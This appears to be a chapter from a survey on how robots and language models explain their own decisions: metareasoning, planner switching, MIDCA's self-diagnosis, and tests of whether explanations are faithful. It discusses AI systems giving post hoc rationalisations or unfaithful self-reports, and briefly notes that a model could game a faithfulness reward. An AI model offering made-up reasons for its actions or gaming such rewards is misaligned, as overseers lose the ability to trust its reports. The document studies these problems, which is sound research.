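The value of computation is the expected gain from further thinking minus a penalty for the computation it uses. *Learning to select computations* (Callaway, Gul and colleagues, 2017) treats deliberation as a decision problem in which the states are the agent's beliefs and the actions are computations that update those beliefs. One extra action ends deliberation and commits the agent to the option that then looks best. The agent should perform the computation with the highest value and stop when none has a positive value.

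Suppose a delivery robot's best known route is worth 10 points. Another round of planning loses 0.5 points through delay and has a 30% chance of finding a route worth 13. The expected gain is 0.3 × (13 − 10) = 0.9, which is more than 0.5, so the robot keeps planning. Later, when it has searched most of the promising corridors, the chance falls to 10%. The expected gain is now 0.3, which is less than 0.5, so the robot stops planning and sets off.

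If someone asks about the delay during the first stage, the robot could say, "I have a route, but there's about a 30% chance of finding a much better one, and that's worth a short wait." After it sets off, it could say, "I took the best route I'd found. I had only about a 10% chance of finding a better one, so it wasn't worth waiting longer." The words "I'd found" matter because the robot stopped planning without ruling out a better route.

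The robot can also work out what would have changed its decision. The expected gain equals the cost when the chance of success is 0.5 / 3, or about 17%, so it could add, "I'd have kept looking if the chance had been better than one in six." If delay had cost half as much, a 10% chance would have been enough. The person can then see that the robot would search longer if the delivery were less urgent. To give these answers, the robot has to store the estimated chance, the possible gain and the cost at the moment it stopped.

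The estimated chance that another round of planning will find a better route may be wrong, and the robot can't easily find out because it sees results only from the rounds it runs. To check whether these estimates are well calibrated, engineers would have to let the planner keep running in the background on some trips after the robot has set off.

The robot in the example also looks only one round ahead. This shortcut is common because finding the best sequence of computations usually takes far too much computation. It is safe when each computation helps less than the one before. Otherwise the robot can stop too soon, as one of Callaway and colleagues' test tasks illustrates. In this task, an agent has to predict which of two outcomes will occur, such as whether a share price will go up or down. Each computation gives it one piece of evidence, and it scores 1 for a correct prediction and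 −1 for a wrong one.

Suppose the agent starts with no leaning and the first piece of evidence points up. If it began by treating every possible strength of evidence as equally likely, it now has a two-thirds chance of being right and an expected score of 0.33. A second piece could at most cancel the first and leave a toss-up, which wouldn't give the agent a reason to predict "down", so the expected score stays at 0.33. Two more pieces could reverse the prediction, which raises the expected score to 0.40. If gathering each piece lowers the score by 0.001, the agent should go on, but an agent that looks only one step ahead will stop. It could truthfully explain, "Another piece of evidence wouldn't have changed my answer," but a listener would also need to know that it never considered gathering two.

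Callaway and colleagues' method estimates the value of continuing as a weighted combination of the benefit of one more computation and the benefit of perfect information, and it tunes the weights by trial. On the prediction task, it scored at most about 5% below the best possible method. It beat the one-step shortcut by 20% on average in the cases where more than one observation was worthwhile. A robot using this method would have more difficulty explaining why it stopped, because it couldn't accurately describe the weighted value it acted on as the chance of finding a route multiplied by the improvement.

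Planning can also continue after the robot has started to act. *Metareasoning for Concurrent Planning and Execution* observes that some search algorithms always commit to one action at a time, while others always commit to the whole path they have explored. It considers letting the algorithm choose how much to commit to as it goes, or whether to search further before the robot moves. To a bystander, a robot that is still searching looks the same as one that is blocked. SemaFORR, whose Advisors sometimes make it wait, can say that it has no room to move forward. A robot that is waiting for its planner should say so too, because the bystander could help by clearing a space only if the robot were blocked.

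### Switching planners when the robot gets stuck

No path planner works best everywhere, so a robot that has several can switch when one fails. *Using Metareasoning on a Mobile Ground Robot to Recover from Path Planning Failures* (Molnar, Mueller and colleagues, 2023) describes a robot that selects a new planner when the current one can't find a feasible path. *Metareasoning Strategies to Correct Navigation Failures of Autonomous Ground Robots* (Molnar, 2024) describes the success rates in this early work as variable, with switching helping in some cases but not all. That tempers the improvement reported in Herrmann's book, which drew on the same work.

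In a thesis that Herrmann supervised, Molnar tested many more ways to decide when to switch and what to switch to. The simulated robot combines a global planner, which lays out a route, with a local planner, which turns the route into movements. Three global planners and two local ones give six combinations. Molnar ran each combination without switching 30 times on two courses, one among buildings and one that continues into a forest. A run failed if the robot took more than two minutes to reach the next waypoint. The table gives the average share of waypoints reached.

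| Planner combination | Among buildings | Buildings and forest |
|---|---|---|
| EASL-MPPI | 82.5% | 97.4% |
| EASL-NLOPT | 87.5% | 68.3% |
| GLS-NLOPT | 57.5% | 84.6% |
| SBPL-NLOPT | 75.8% | 50.0% |
| SBPL-MPPI | 58.3% | 72.1% |
| GLS-MPPI | 25.0% | 72.1% |

Molnar gave up on using the planners' own progress messages, such as "Local planner is stuck", to trigger a switch because they were often wrong. Some indicated a failure while the robot was driving towards its goal, and others indicated progress while it was trapped behind an obstacle. The messages would be easy to turn into explanations, but a robot that repeated them to explain its switches would sometimes mislead people about its own planning.

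The triggers that Molnar kept measure how far the robot has moved. One kind requires the robot to move at least a set percentage of the distance it could cover in a straight line at top speed. Suppose the top speed is 2 metres per second and the requirement is 50%. Five seconds after its last milestone, the robot must be at least 5 metres away from it, and after ten seconds at least 10 metres away. If it is only 9 metres away at the second check, the trigger fires. If the robot gets 30 metres away, the distance required for the full 30 seconds, it sets a new milestone and the count starts again. Molnar tested nine percentages, from 10% to 90%.

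The other kind uses a fixed distance and time. On the course among buildings, the robot had to get 26 metres from its milestone within 30 seconds, and on the forest course 11 metres. One version resets the milestone as soon as the robot has gone far enough. A second version measures the distance only after the 30 seconds have passed, so it can detect a robot that sets off and then doubles back.

When a trigger fires, the metareasoning program shuts down the current planners, reverses the robot for two seconds and starts new ones. One policy works through a fixed list of the five planner combinations that had reached the most waypoints on average, in the order of the table. Another uses a list based on the time taken between waypoints. Others alternate between two combinations or restart the same one.

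Switching helped a robot with a weak planner but not one with a good planner. On the course among buildings, Molnar compared the first list under all eleven triggers with each of its five combinations running alone. Under four triggers, the robot finished significantly closer to its goal than with SBPL-MPPI or GLS-NLOPT alone. Under five others, including the three strictest percentages, it finished significantly farther away than with either of the two best combinations. Molnar reports no trigger under which switching beat those two. EASL-NLOPT, the first entry in the second list, outperformed that list under all nine percentage triggers but did not differ significantly from it under the fixed-distance triggers.

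The strictest settings may have caused needless switches. At 90%, a robot passes the test only if it travels almost straight at almost full speed, so it can fail while steering normally around a building. If it then explains, "I changed planners because I was stuck", that may be false. It would be more accurate to say, "I changed planners because I was still within 26 metres of where I'd been 30 seconds earlier", because that is the test the robot applied.

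A person may also ask why the robot chose that particular replacement. If the robot follows a fixed list, the true answer is that the planner came next. The robot doesn't check whether the new planner suits its surroundings. In the table, switching from EASL-NLOPT to GLS-NLOPT gives the robot a weaker combination among buildings but a stronger one on the forest course. "I switched to a planner that works better here" would be a post hoc rationalisation in both places, even though it might well be true on the forest course.

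Molnar's robot doesn't explain its switches, and it records little that could be used to explain them. At the end of each run, it saves the policy, the course, the outcome, the time, the waypoints reached, the final position and the number of times the trigger fired. The record leaves out when and where each switch happened and how far the robot had moved. The program that decides to switch also shuts down and restarts during the switch, so it loses any reasons it held only in memory. Writing one line to a log before the shutdown would preserve the measured distance, the threshold, and the old and new planners.

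*Learning Metareasoning Policies for Motion Planning*, another thesis that Herrmann supervised, replaces the fixed rules with a neural network. The network learns from images from the robot's front camera and chooses among eight planner combinations. The thesis compares it with two rule-based policies in simulation and reports that metareasoning improved the robot's success rate. Unlike a fixed list, the network can take the surroundings into account, but its choices are harder to explain. A robot could show the image and name the planner that the network chose, but it would have no readable reason why that image led to that planner.

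Korpan's 2021 robot controller comes closest to explaining a change of method to a person, because it brings in another planner when the robot stops making progress and explains itself in ordinary language. But Korpan doesn't list a change of planner among the things it explains. If the robot explained only the movement that followed, a person would learn where it was now heading but not that its usual way of choosing actions had failed.

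### How MIDCA diagnoses its own reasoning

MIDCA, the architecture behind the gardening agent that killed a native plant with herbicide, keeps a much fuller record. Its trace alternates between mental states and mental actions. Each mental state records the current goal, the list of goals, the current plan, the model of the world, any discrepancies, any explanations and the last action taken. The mental actions include perceiving, explaining a discrepancy, choosing a goal and planning. After every phase of its ordinary reasoning, MIDCA runs a complete meta-level cycle, which compares the trace with what that phase should have produced.

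In the garden, the explaining phase should have added an explanation for the dead plant, but the entry is empty. Cox and colleagues describe how the meta-level deals with this:

1. It searches a library of explanation patterns for one that fits the failure. The pattern it finds attributes the missing explanation to three facts together: the agent sprayed, no other agent was nearby, and the agent's knowledge of spraying is incomplete.
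2. It looks for a cause that it can remove, and sets itself the goal of learning a better model of spraying.
3. It makes a plan to reach that goal. Here the plan has a single step, which is to run a learning program.
4. The learning program compares examples from failed plans and finds, for instance, that spraying one square also affects the square to its north. MIDCA adds this effect to its model and returns to ordinary reasoning.

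MIDCA bases its diagnosis on the pattern and doesn't test that diagnosis separately. If the agent had seen another gardener spraying the native plant, it would have had an explanation, and the meta-level would have had nothing to repair. But if another gardener had sprayed the plant without the agent seeing, the same pattern would presumably have fitted, and MIDCA would have wrongly attributed the problem to its own knowledge. A trace can therefore be an accurate record of the agent's reasoning even when the agent's conclusion about itself is false.

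Cox and colleagues tested the agent in simulated gardens with between 1 and 20 goals, running 2,000 trials with a 75:25 ratio of native to invasive plants and 2,000 more at 60:40. It achieved a larger share of its goals than a standard planning agent at both ratios, but the difference was smaller at 60:40. The standard agent could neither learn nor reject a harmful goal, so the test doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the meta-level and how much from learning. Cox and colleagues regard deliberate learning as part of metacognition and think it would be problematic to separate the two in an experiment.

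MIDCA's internal diagnoses identify something to repair in a form that suits a planner, consisting of a discrepancy, an outdated action model and a goal to learn. A person is more likely to ask about the resulting behaviour. After learning about the herbicide, the agent can refuse to spray an invasive plant next to a native one. If a supervisor asks why it left that plant alone, it should answer, "Spraying it would also kill the native plant beside it." If the supervisor then asks why it sprayed in the same situation last week, the agent needs the trace to answer, "I didn't know then that the spray spreads. I found out when I couldn't explain why a native plant had died." MIDCA holds the material for both answers, but someone would have to build the part that selects the relevant entries and puts them into words.

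### Replacing one goal with another

Cox and colleagues have implemented three kinds of repair, in which the meta-level learns, changes the reasoning method or changes the goal. When resources are scarce, for example, it might substitute an easier goal that serves the same purpose. Suppose an agent's goal is a tower of four blocks with mortar in all three joints, but the agent has enough mortar for only one joint. The planner returns nothing, the meta-level detects that the plan entry is empty, and it changes the goal to a tower without mortar.

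Suppose someone asks the agent why the tower has no mortar. If the trace records only that planning failed, the agent can truthfully say only, "I couldn't find a plan for a mortared tower, so I built one without." To say that it lacked enough mortar, the agent would need further evidence, such as a second planning attempt that succeeded when enough mortar was added to its model. It could then tell the person that three portions of mortar would have allowed the original tower.

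An agent can also give up a goal before it tries to plan for it. MIDCA can suspend a goal when it predicts that it will lack the resources, then look for another agent to take the goal over. Cox and colleagues note that the first agent must then make a request, explain to the other agent why it needs help, and negotiate the favour. They only sketch this process, and the explanation is meant for an agent that might accept the work. A human supervisor might want to know something else, such as which goal the first agent kept instead.

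### Watching whether the reason for a goal still holds

*Explanation-based Goal Monitors for Autonomous Agents* (Dannenhauer, Molineaux and Cox, 2019) deals with a goal that loses its purpose because the explanation behind it was wrong. In the paper, a MIDCA agent collects wood in the video game Minecraft. While the agent is heading to a tree, its health drops unexpectedly. It identifies two possible causes, a skeleton archer nearby or an arrow trap, but can't see either. It creates a goal for each, to remove the skeleton or to disarm the trap, and starts with the one it ranks first.

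The agent also attaches a monitor to the assumption behind each goal. If the agent sees a trap, the monitor changes the current goal to disarming it. If the agent comes to believe that there is no skeleton, the monitor removes the goal that assumed there was one and moves on to the next. When no goals remain, the agent stops looking for the cause.

Strictly speaking, much of this is ordinary reasoning about the world, and the monitors belong to the interpretation phase of MIDCA's lower cycle. They are useful for explanation because they connect each goal to the belief that justified it. A robot that stores the monitor along with its current goal can say why it adopted the goal and what made it change its mind, as well as what it is trying to do.

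Dannenhauer and colleagues compared this agent with one that explained the damage but didn't monitor its explanation, and with one that ignored the damage and kept collecting wood. Each agent had three lives on a 10-by-10 grid with seven trees, five skeletons and up to six traps. The researchers tested four different numbers of traps, with 50 trials for each. Without traps, the two agents that explained the damage did about equally well, because they were right to guess first that a skeleton had caused it. As traps became more common, the agent that monitored its explanation did better. With six traps, the agent that explained without monitoring did slightly worse than the one that ignored the damage, because it kept hunting for a skeleton while the traps continued to hurt it.

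The agent with monitors uses its explanations only to choose goals and doesn't present them to a person, but they would need little translation. If a player asked why it had turned around, the answer could be, "My health dropped, and I thought a skeleton had shot me. I didn't find one, so I'm looking for a trap, the only other cause I know of." The agent couldn't say how likely it thought the skeleton was, because it ranks its explanations without calculating their probabilities. Dannenhauer and colleagues leave that calculation to future work.

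## Testing whether an explanation is true to the reasoning

An explanation can be faithful to the robot's reasoning and still leave out something the listener needs or repeat a mistake the robot made about the world, so faithfulness, completeness and accuracy are separate questions.

Suppose a hospital robot carrying soup has to choose between entering a lift and waiting for the next one. It adds up points for and against entering, and enters if the total is above zero. Saving time counts 5 points in favour. A person in the lift counts 4 against, the soup 3 against because a jolt could spill it, and the rush hour 0.5 against. The total is −2.5, so the robot waits. When a nurse asks why, it answers, "Because there was someone in the lift."

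This explanation is faithful, because the robot did detect a person and would otherwise have entered. But it isn't complete enough for a nurse to predict what the robot will do tomorrow. She would expect it to wait whenever someone is in the lift, but if it were carrying linen instead of soup, the total would be 0.5 and it would get in. The explanation may also be faithful to the robot's reasoning but factually wrong, for example if the "person" was the nurse's reflection in the mirror at the back of the lift.

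Now suppose that a language model generates the robot's answers, and that its input includes a maintenance notice for the lift. It outputs, "Because the lift was about to close for repairs." This is true, but the robot's planner had no information about the notice, so the answer is unfaithful to the planner's reasoning.

Engineers would repair each fault in a different place: the mirror in the robot's perception, the missing soup in the rule that selects reasons, and the maintenance notice in the program that writes the answers.

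### The argument against post hoc rationalisation

Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2021), in *Explaining in Time*, argue that robots working among people should give them accurate accounts of how they operate. They object that research on explainable AI has shifted from explaining systems to "interpreting" them, offering an understandable approximation that may miss the real cause. People near a robot act on what it tells them, so a plausible explanation unconnected to its decision-making can mislead them about what it will do next.

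They think people will want three kinds of account from such a robot. A causal account describes the processes that led to the action and the situation as the robot represented it. This account matters most after a failure. A robot that dropped a cup because its grip failed needs a different fix from one that let go because it mistakenly believed someone had told it to.

A purposive account describes what the robot was trying to do, which helps people plan around it. Arnold and colleagues describe a patrol robot near Los Angeles whose job included telling people not to litter. During a fight, a bystander pressed the robot's buttons to call the police, but no call went through and the robot kept patrolling. It could at least have explained what its job was and that only a city official could redirect it.

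A justificatory account refers to the social rules that shaped an action. If a robot with a low battery stays still because a child is standing in front of its charger, the robot looks broken unless it mentions the child. Arnold and colleagues insist that any rule a robot cites must actually guide it. They call it "crass and manipulative" for a robot to say it was "just trying to help" when nothing in its design represents helping.

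One of their cases shows why this condition matters. A delivery robot in Pittsburgh waited for a crossing light on the sloped part of the kerb, which left a student in a wheelchair stuck in the street. The robot could truthfully have said that it was waiting for the light, but not that it had weighed the student's safety, because it had no concept of blocking someone's way.

They also borrow an example from the philosophy of science. Anyone who knows the sun's angle can work out a flagpole's height from the length of its shadow, but the shadow doesn't explain the height. Similarly, a pattern that predicts a robot's behaviour doesn't necessarily cause it.

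### A robot that answers from its own rules

To show that accurate accounts are feasible, Arnold and colleagues describe a simulated robot in a shop that sells a watch and a pair of glasses. It can afford only one of them. It has two rules, written in a logic where F means "at some time", G means "always" and ¬ means "not":

∀*x*. F(holding(*x*) ∧ leftStore)

∀*x*. G¬(holding(*x*) ∧ ¬bought(*x*) ∧ leftStore)

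One rule requires the robot to leave the shop holding every object, and another forbids it from leaving with anything it hasn't bought. The ban on shoplifting has a higher priority, so no number of extra objects can outweigh one theft. The robot therefore buys the glasses and leaves.

When someone asks why its behaviour had a certain property, the robot first checks whether the behaviour did have that property. It then checks whether any other course of action was possible. If so, it finds the alternative that best satisfies its rules and compares it with what it did. When asked why it didn't leave with everything, it replies, "that would have broken more important rules". When questioned further, it describes the alternative (picking up both objects, paying only for the watch and walking out) and explains that stealing the glasses is worse than going without the watch.

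This answer faithfully explains why the robot left the watch behind, because the rules and priorities it cites also produced the plan. It is less faithful as a record of the robot's earlier reasoning, because the robot considers that particular theft only when someone asks. Arnold and colleagues call the robot's answers "accurate, but imprecise" and rely on follow-up questions to fill in the detail.

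The method can't yet work out some details of an explanation. For example, if someone asks why the robot didn't buy everything, it replies that this was impossible but can't explain that it didn't have enough money. The robot also has perfect knowledge of its surroundings, and its actions always have the expected result. Nothing like the mirror in the lift can therefore happen, so the shop example can't show how the robot would explain an action based on a mistake. Arnold and colleagues accept that they would have to drop these assumptions to use the method on a physical robot.

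### The case for a simpler account

A critic could reply that most people don't want an accurate account of a robot's processing and would do better with something simpler. Arnold and colleagues partly agree, saying that a person on a street or in a hospital room can't wait for a full audit of the robot's design, that every explanation must select among causes, and that in some tasks being able to predict the robot matters more than having an explanation.

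Nirenburg, McShane and colleagues, in *Explaining Explaining*, also oppose post hoc accounts, but they point out that adding content doesn't always improve an explanation. They see no point in asking a robot exactly how it keeps its balance on uneven ground. Their simulated drone and ground vehicle, which search a flat for lost keys, display their reasoning in English but leave out anything controlled by machine learning, such as movement.

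There is also evidence that a self-report can be useful even when nobody has shown that it is true. In *Beyond Confidence*, Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026) had 12 language models attempt 38 kinds of task and then rate themselves from 1 to 10 on confidence and six other scales, including effort and ability. On standard tasks, the best single scale separated failures from successes better than confidence did, raising the AUC by an average of 10.1 percentage points for proprietary models and 8.4 for open ones. Effort and ability were usually the best scales. Bhattacharyya and colleagues don't claim that a model that reports great effort has actually made an effort, but a user could still sensibly double-check the answers that a model rates as hard work.

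This reply confuses simplified accounts with surrogate accounts. A simplified account leaves out some of the real reasons, as the hospital robot did when it mentioned only the person in the lift. Such an account can be entirely faithful, and Arnold and colleagues don't object to it. A surrogate account replaces the real reasons with a rule that fits the robot's past behaviour. Suppose the robot usually carries soup at lunchtime, when there is always someone in the lift. The rule "It waits when it's carrying soup" then predicts its behaviour almost perfectly. The rule fails when the robot takes soup to an empty lift at three in the afternoon, because the total is then 2 and the robot gets in.

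Such a surrogate is acceptable as a forecast if the robot presents it as one, for instance by saying, "I usually wait when I'm carrying soup." It is a poor basis for changing the robot's behaviour or deciding who was at fault, because both require knowing what caused the behaviour. Arnold and colleagues are therefore right not to call surrogates explanations. However, they support their position only with examples and argument, and report no experiment on whether people make better decisions with the accurate account.

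### Removing a reason and rerunning the decision

Debrief, which removes facts from a stored situation to find a simulated pilot's reasons, suggests a way to test explanations that come from any source:

1. Restore the situation and rerun the decision unchanged, to confirm that the robot makes the same choice.
2. Remove or alter the reason that the explanation cites. Before rerunning the decision, write down what the robot should do if the explanation is faithful.
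3. Rerun the decision and compare the result with the prediction.
4. Restore the cited reason, then do the same with each reason that the explanation leaves out.

For the hospital robot, the test gives these results:

| Removed from the situation | Total for entering | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −2.5 | Wait |
| Person in the lift (cited) | 1.5 | Enter |
| Soup (not cited) | 0.5 | Enter |
| Rush hour (not cited) | −2 | Wait |

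The cited reason passes the test because removing it changes the robot's choice as predicted. The soup result shows that the explanation omits an equally important reason, as SemaFORR's answer omitted the Advisor that settled its close decision. The rush hour made no difference, so the robot was right to leave it out. The reruns can't show that the person was a reflection, so someone has to check the sensor data or look in the lift to find that out.

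Writing down a prediction guards against a false pass. If deleting an entry crashes the planner, the robot's behaviour changes, but this doesn't show that the robot was acting on the deleted reason. Tests of language models use a similar safeguard. *Breaking the Chain* (2026) uses tasks in which a fixed rule turns an intermediate result into a decision, such as adding up the marks on a grading sheet, so every edit to the sheet has one correct effect. The tester corrects or alters the sheet and checks whether the model's decision matches the edited version. *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (2026) counts a step as a cause only if changing it moves the answer to a target known in advance, so a drop in performance is not enough.

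Removing one reason at a time can miss reasons that are each enough to produce the same action. If the person and the soup each counted 6 points against entering, the robot would still wait after the tester removed either one, and would enter only if both were removed. The tester then has to try combinations of reasons, and ten reasons have 1,023 combinations. Testing them all is manageable if each run of the planner takes milliseconds, but not if it takes minutes.

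A robot can also replace evidence that a tester removes. *Learning to Seek Evidence* (2025) describes an image-reading tool that selects the region it will treat as relevant. Masking the regions that people had marked as important lowered the tool's score, but masking the region the tool had selected had no effect, presumably because it found other evidence elsewhere. If a tester hides a person from the hospital robot's camera, the robot may still detect that person with its laser. Removing the robot's belief that someone is there is therefore safer than removing one source of that belief.

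If the decision involves chance, one rerun proves little, and the tester should compare probabilities. *LIFT* (2025) scores a step in a language model's reasoning by how far the logarithm of the answer's probability falls when someone alters that step:

score = log *p*(answer with the original step) − log *p*(answer with the altered step).

If altering a step lowers the probability of the answer from 0.9 to 0.3, the score is ln(0.9/0.3), or about 1.10. If the probability falls only to 0.85, the score is about 0.06, which means the step had little effect on the answer.

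### When a language model gives the reasons

A robot may use a conventional planner to make a decision and a language model only to put the planner's record into words. An engineer can then easily check the explanation by comparing each statement with the record.

Checking an explanation is harder when the language model that gives it also chose the action. A language model writes by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text, so if someone asks it afterwards why the robot waited, it generates an answer that fits the conversation. That answer may draw on traces of the computation that chose the action, but nothing in the model's design guarantees this. The model's training text contains many sensible reasons for waiting outside a lift, so it can produce one even if that reason played no part in the decision. Nirenburg and colleagues avoid the problem by keeping language models out of any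 reasoning that the robot may have to explain.

Many models write out their reasoning before deciding what to do. This text can influence the decision, so a tester can edit it and look for an effect. *RFEval* (2026) counts such reasoning as faithful only if it causally influences the rest of the output and the output takes a consistent position from the reasoning to the answer. Without the second condition, a model could pass by reacting arbitrarily to an edit.

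The presence of text can also affect a model, whatever the text says. *Why2Speak* (2026), which studies models that decide whether to intervene, therefore compares complete reasoning with truncated reasoning and with neutral filler. If filler works as well as the real reasoning, the content of the reasoning had no effect. *Why2Speak* also trains models to depend on their reasoning. A correct decision earns a reward of 1, or 1.3 if the model decides differently when its reasoning is truncated. This encourages dependence but doesn't guarantee honesty, because a model could earn the bonus by always leaving its decision to the last sentence of its reasoning, whatever that sentence said.

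### Can language models report on their own processing?

Researchers disagree about whether a language model can observe its own computation. If it can, its answers to "why?" might be more than plausible text.

In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) set two conditions for counting a model's report as introspection. The report must depend on internal states that nobody could infer from the input alone, which they call privileged access. It must also come from a second-order computation, one that represents something about the model's own states. They then re-examined experiments that other researchers had taken as evidence of introspection.

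In one kind of experiment, researchers measure a model's internal activity as it reads some text, sort the measurements into categories, and ask the model to predict the category for new examples. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues (2026) did this with measurements of how strongly a model holds two conflicting beliefs, such as that the capital of France is Paris and that it is Rome. With three categories, Llama 3-70B was right 46% of the time for the true belief and 54% for the false one. Singh and colleagues trained a simple classifier that saw only two names from each example, such as "France" and "Rome", in the form they take before the model has processed them. It was right 50% and 55% of the time. The classifier also beat Gemma 3-27B, by 8 or 9 percentage points. The models may still have used their internal activity to make their predictions, but their scores don't show this, since the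 classifier did better using only the names.

The other kind of experiment alters the model's internal activity directly. In 2025 Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, added a pattern that represents a concept to the activity of Claude models and asked whether they noticed an injected "thought". They sometimes did, with few false alarms. Singh and colleagues suspected that the models were noticing only that something was odd. They added trials that left the model's internal activity alone but used a strange prompt, such as one stating that the model was obsessed with the concept. Gemma 3-27B reported 11% of the real injections and never reported one when both its activity and the prompt were unaltered. But it also reported an injection in 49% of the trials where only the prompt was strange.

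They then offered the models a third answer, that someone had manipulated the prompt. The table shows Llama 3.1-70B's answers under one of the two wordings they tried.

| What the researchers did | Model answered "nothing" | Model answered "injected thought" | Model answered "manipulated prompt" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 66% | 12% | 22% |
| Injected a thought | 22% | 40% | 38% |
| Manipulated the prompt | 55% | 17% | 28% |

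When the researchers had injected a thought, the model usually noticed something but blamed the prompt almost as often as the injected thought. Singh and colleagues conclude that the reports reflect a general sensitivity to irregularity. That conclusion doesn't fit this table perfectly, because the model missed more than half of the strange prompts. Still, the model couldn't reliably say what had happened to it. Singh and colleagues claim only that these experiments fail to establish introspection, not that the models lack it.

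Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, reach a more favourable conclusion with a different definition. They call a model introspective if it can accurately compute facts about its own behaviour without first acting it out. Their benchmark has 796 items in four tasks, and models must answer without writing any reasoning. In the first task, a model predicts the word at a given position, from first to tenth, in the response it would give to a prompt. In the second, it predicts which side of an ethical dilemma it would choose after reasoning at length. In the third, it identifies which of five wordings of a question led to a given response. In the fourth, it writes clues from which a fresh copy of itself can guess a secret word.

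Scores on the word task ranged from 38% to 60%, while nearly every model scored above 90% on the clues. Models generally predicted their own behaviour better than other models predicted it (*p* = 0.021). Naphade and colleagues take this as evidence of privileged access.

Naphade and colleagues also looked for a mechanism in Qwen3-32B. When the model has to predict its choice in a dilemma, it spreads its attention more widely over the prompt than when it simply answers. Transferring this attention pattern to the simple answer accounted for only 23.9% of the difference between the two cases. They suggest that the wider attention produces a more careful analysis. If so, the model may be making a better attempt at the decision and reporting the result, without observing any state of its own.

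Singh and colleagues raise a similar point about earlier work in which models predicted themselves. A model can simulate its likely response internally and report the result, which would give it privileged access but no second-order representation. The two papers therefore differ more in their definitions of introspection than in their data. For explaining a robot's decisions, privileged access and accuracy matter more than the second-order condition, since a simple alarm that reliably detected the cause of a decision would be good enough. But a robot can predict its choice without knowing the cause. It might correctly predict that it will wait for the next lift and still be wrong about whether the soup or the person made the difference.

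Plunkett and colleagues (2025) ran the experiment closest to that problem, which Singh and colleagues describe as the most carefully controlled positive result. They trained two models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, to make choices on behalf of 100 imaginary people, such as which flat to buy. They gave each person random weights for five features and trained the models only on examples of choices, never on the weights. When asked how heavily they weighted each feature, the models gave answers that correlated with the weights behind their choices at 0.54 and 0.50. Models without this training couldn't guess the weights. A correlation of 0.54 means the reports accounted for about 29% of the variation in the weights, so they were informative but would often mislead someone about a particular choice. Further training on accurate self-reports raised the correlations to 0.74 and 0.75. The models may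 have stored facts about their general preferences during training, in which case their reports came from those facts and not from observing a decision.

The survey *Metacognition in LLMs* by Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026) reports mixed findings on models' knowledge of their own limits and describes their ability to detect injected concepts as fragile. It also reports that leading models largely fail to express their internal uncertainty faithfully. But it cites a study in which GPT-5 was about as good as people at describing how it weighed different factors. The same study didn't find this ability in GPT-4o. People aren't a demanding standard, since they often invent explanations for their own behaviour, as Singh and colleagues note.

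The survey also counts the work of Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues as evidence that models can monitor their beliefs, including causal evidence from injecting one of the two competing answers. Singh and colleagues reply that if a model computes its prediction from the names in the prompt, injecting a name will change the prediction too. Their classifier makes this explanation plausible, so the survey's more favourable interpretation needs further support. Singh and colleagues ran their own injection tests on open models from 2024 and 2025. Newer models might do better, since the survey finds some evidence that these abilities grow with model size.

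### Tests on robots

All of these experiments tested language models answering in text, not robots explaining physical actions. The closest tests on robots examine the reasoning that a vision-language-action model writes before the robot moves.

*Fast ECoT* (2025) measures how much a robot's movement depends on its written reasoning. The researchers stop the model after each step of reasoning, force it to produce a movement, and compare this with the movement it produces after all the steps. The distance between the two movements is the sum of the absolute differences between the numbers that specify them. If the full reasoning leads to (0.10, 0.00, −0.05) and the interrupted reasoning to (0.02, 0.03, −0.05), the distance is 0.08 + 0.03 + 0, or 0.11. A larger distance means the movement depended more on the missing steps.

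On LIBERO, a set of simulated manipulation tasks, the score was notably low when the model had written no reasoning, meaning that it moved much as it would have anyway. The researchers suggest that this is because they built it from an earlier model that acted without reasoning. The measure shows whether later text changes the movement, but not whether the reasons in that text caused the change. A comparison with neutral filler would help to show whether they did.

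Other work checks whether a robot does what it wrote. *Do What You Say* (2025) defines a faithfulness gap as a mismatch between the robot's written plan and the physical outcome of its actions. This gap is worth measuring because a robot that announces one thing and does another can be dangerous. But a robot can match its plan without having followed it. If the hospital robot wrote "someone is in the lift, so I'll wait" while carrying soup, and its controller always waited when it was carrying soup, the text and the action would match even though the person in the lift had no effect on the decision.

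*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) distinguishes functionality, whether written reasoning improves performance, from faithfulness, whether the reasoning reflects the process that produces the action. According to the paper, most training methods have aimed at functionality, and researchers who do consider faithfulness usually check only that the text and the action are broadly consistent.

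A tester could also change "someone is in the lift" to "the lift is empty" in the hospital robot's written reasoning, while leaving the camera image unchanged. If the robot still waited, the sentence did not affect its decision. If it entered instead, the sentence mattered, but this would also mean that a false sentence can override the camera. The tester could then restore the text and replace the soup in the image with linen. If the robot now got in with the person, the soup had influenced its decision without appearing in its reasons.

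## Wording and timing the explanation for a person

Even a faithful explanation can be of little use to the person who hears it. While the hospital robot waits by the lift with its soup, it could explain itself as soon as it decides to wait, or only when the nurse asks. It could mention just the person in the lift, or list every point it weighed for and against entering. It could also compare waiting with getting in, if the nurse expected it to get in. The wording could come from a programmer's template or from a language model.

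Researchers have tested all these choices with people, mostly in small online studies. Many of the explanations they tested didn't come from metareasoning, which limits what the results show about explanations that do.

### Before or after the failure

LeMasurier, Gautam and colleagues (2024), in *Reactive or Proactive*, compared a robot that explains a failure after it happens with one that explains it beforehand. They filmed a Fetch, a one-armed robot on wheels, as it tried to complete a kit of gearbox parts by moving a screw from a bin to a tray. In some videos the bin was empty, in others an experimenter moved the bin while the robot was looking for screws, and in the rest the tray was out of reach.

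The robot ran a behaviour tree in every video. The reactive version named the step that had failed. The proactive version also had assumption checkers, which test conditions that the plan relies on, so it could speak before attempting an action that was likely to fail. Each version filled in a template:

| Version | Template |
|---|---|
| No explanation | "I could not complete my task." |
| Reactive | "I could not [subgoal] because I was not able to [action]." |
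| Proactive | "[Violated assumption] so I will not be able to [subgoal]." |

The researchers recruited 224 people online and analysed the answers of 186. Each person watched three videos, which together covered all three versions and all three failures. After each video, they chose the cause of the failure from a list. The table shows how many chose correctly.

| Failure | No explanation | Reactive | Proactive |
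|---|---|---|---|
| Bin empty | 24% | 38% | 63% |
| Bin moved | 59% | 57% | 73% |
| Caddy out of reach | 33% | 39% | 81% |

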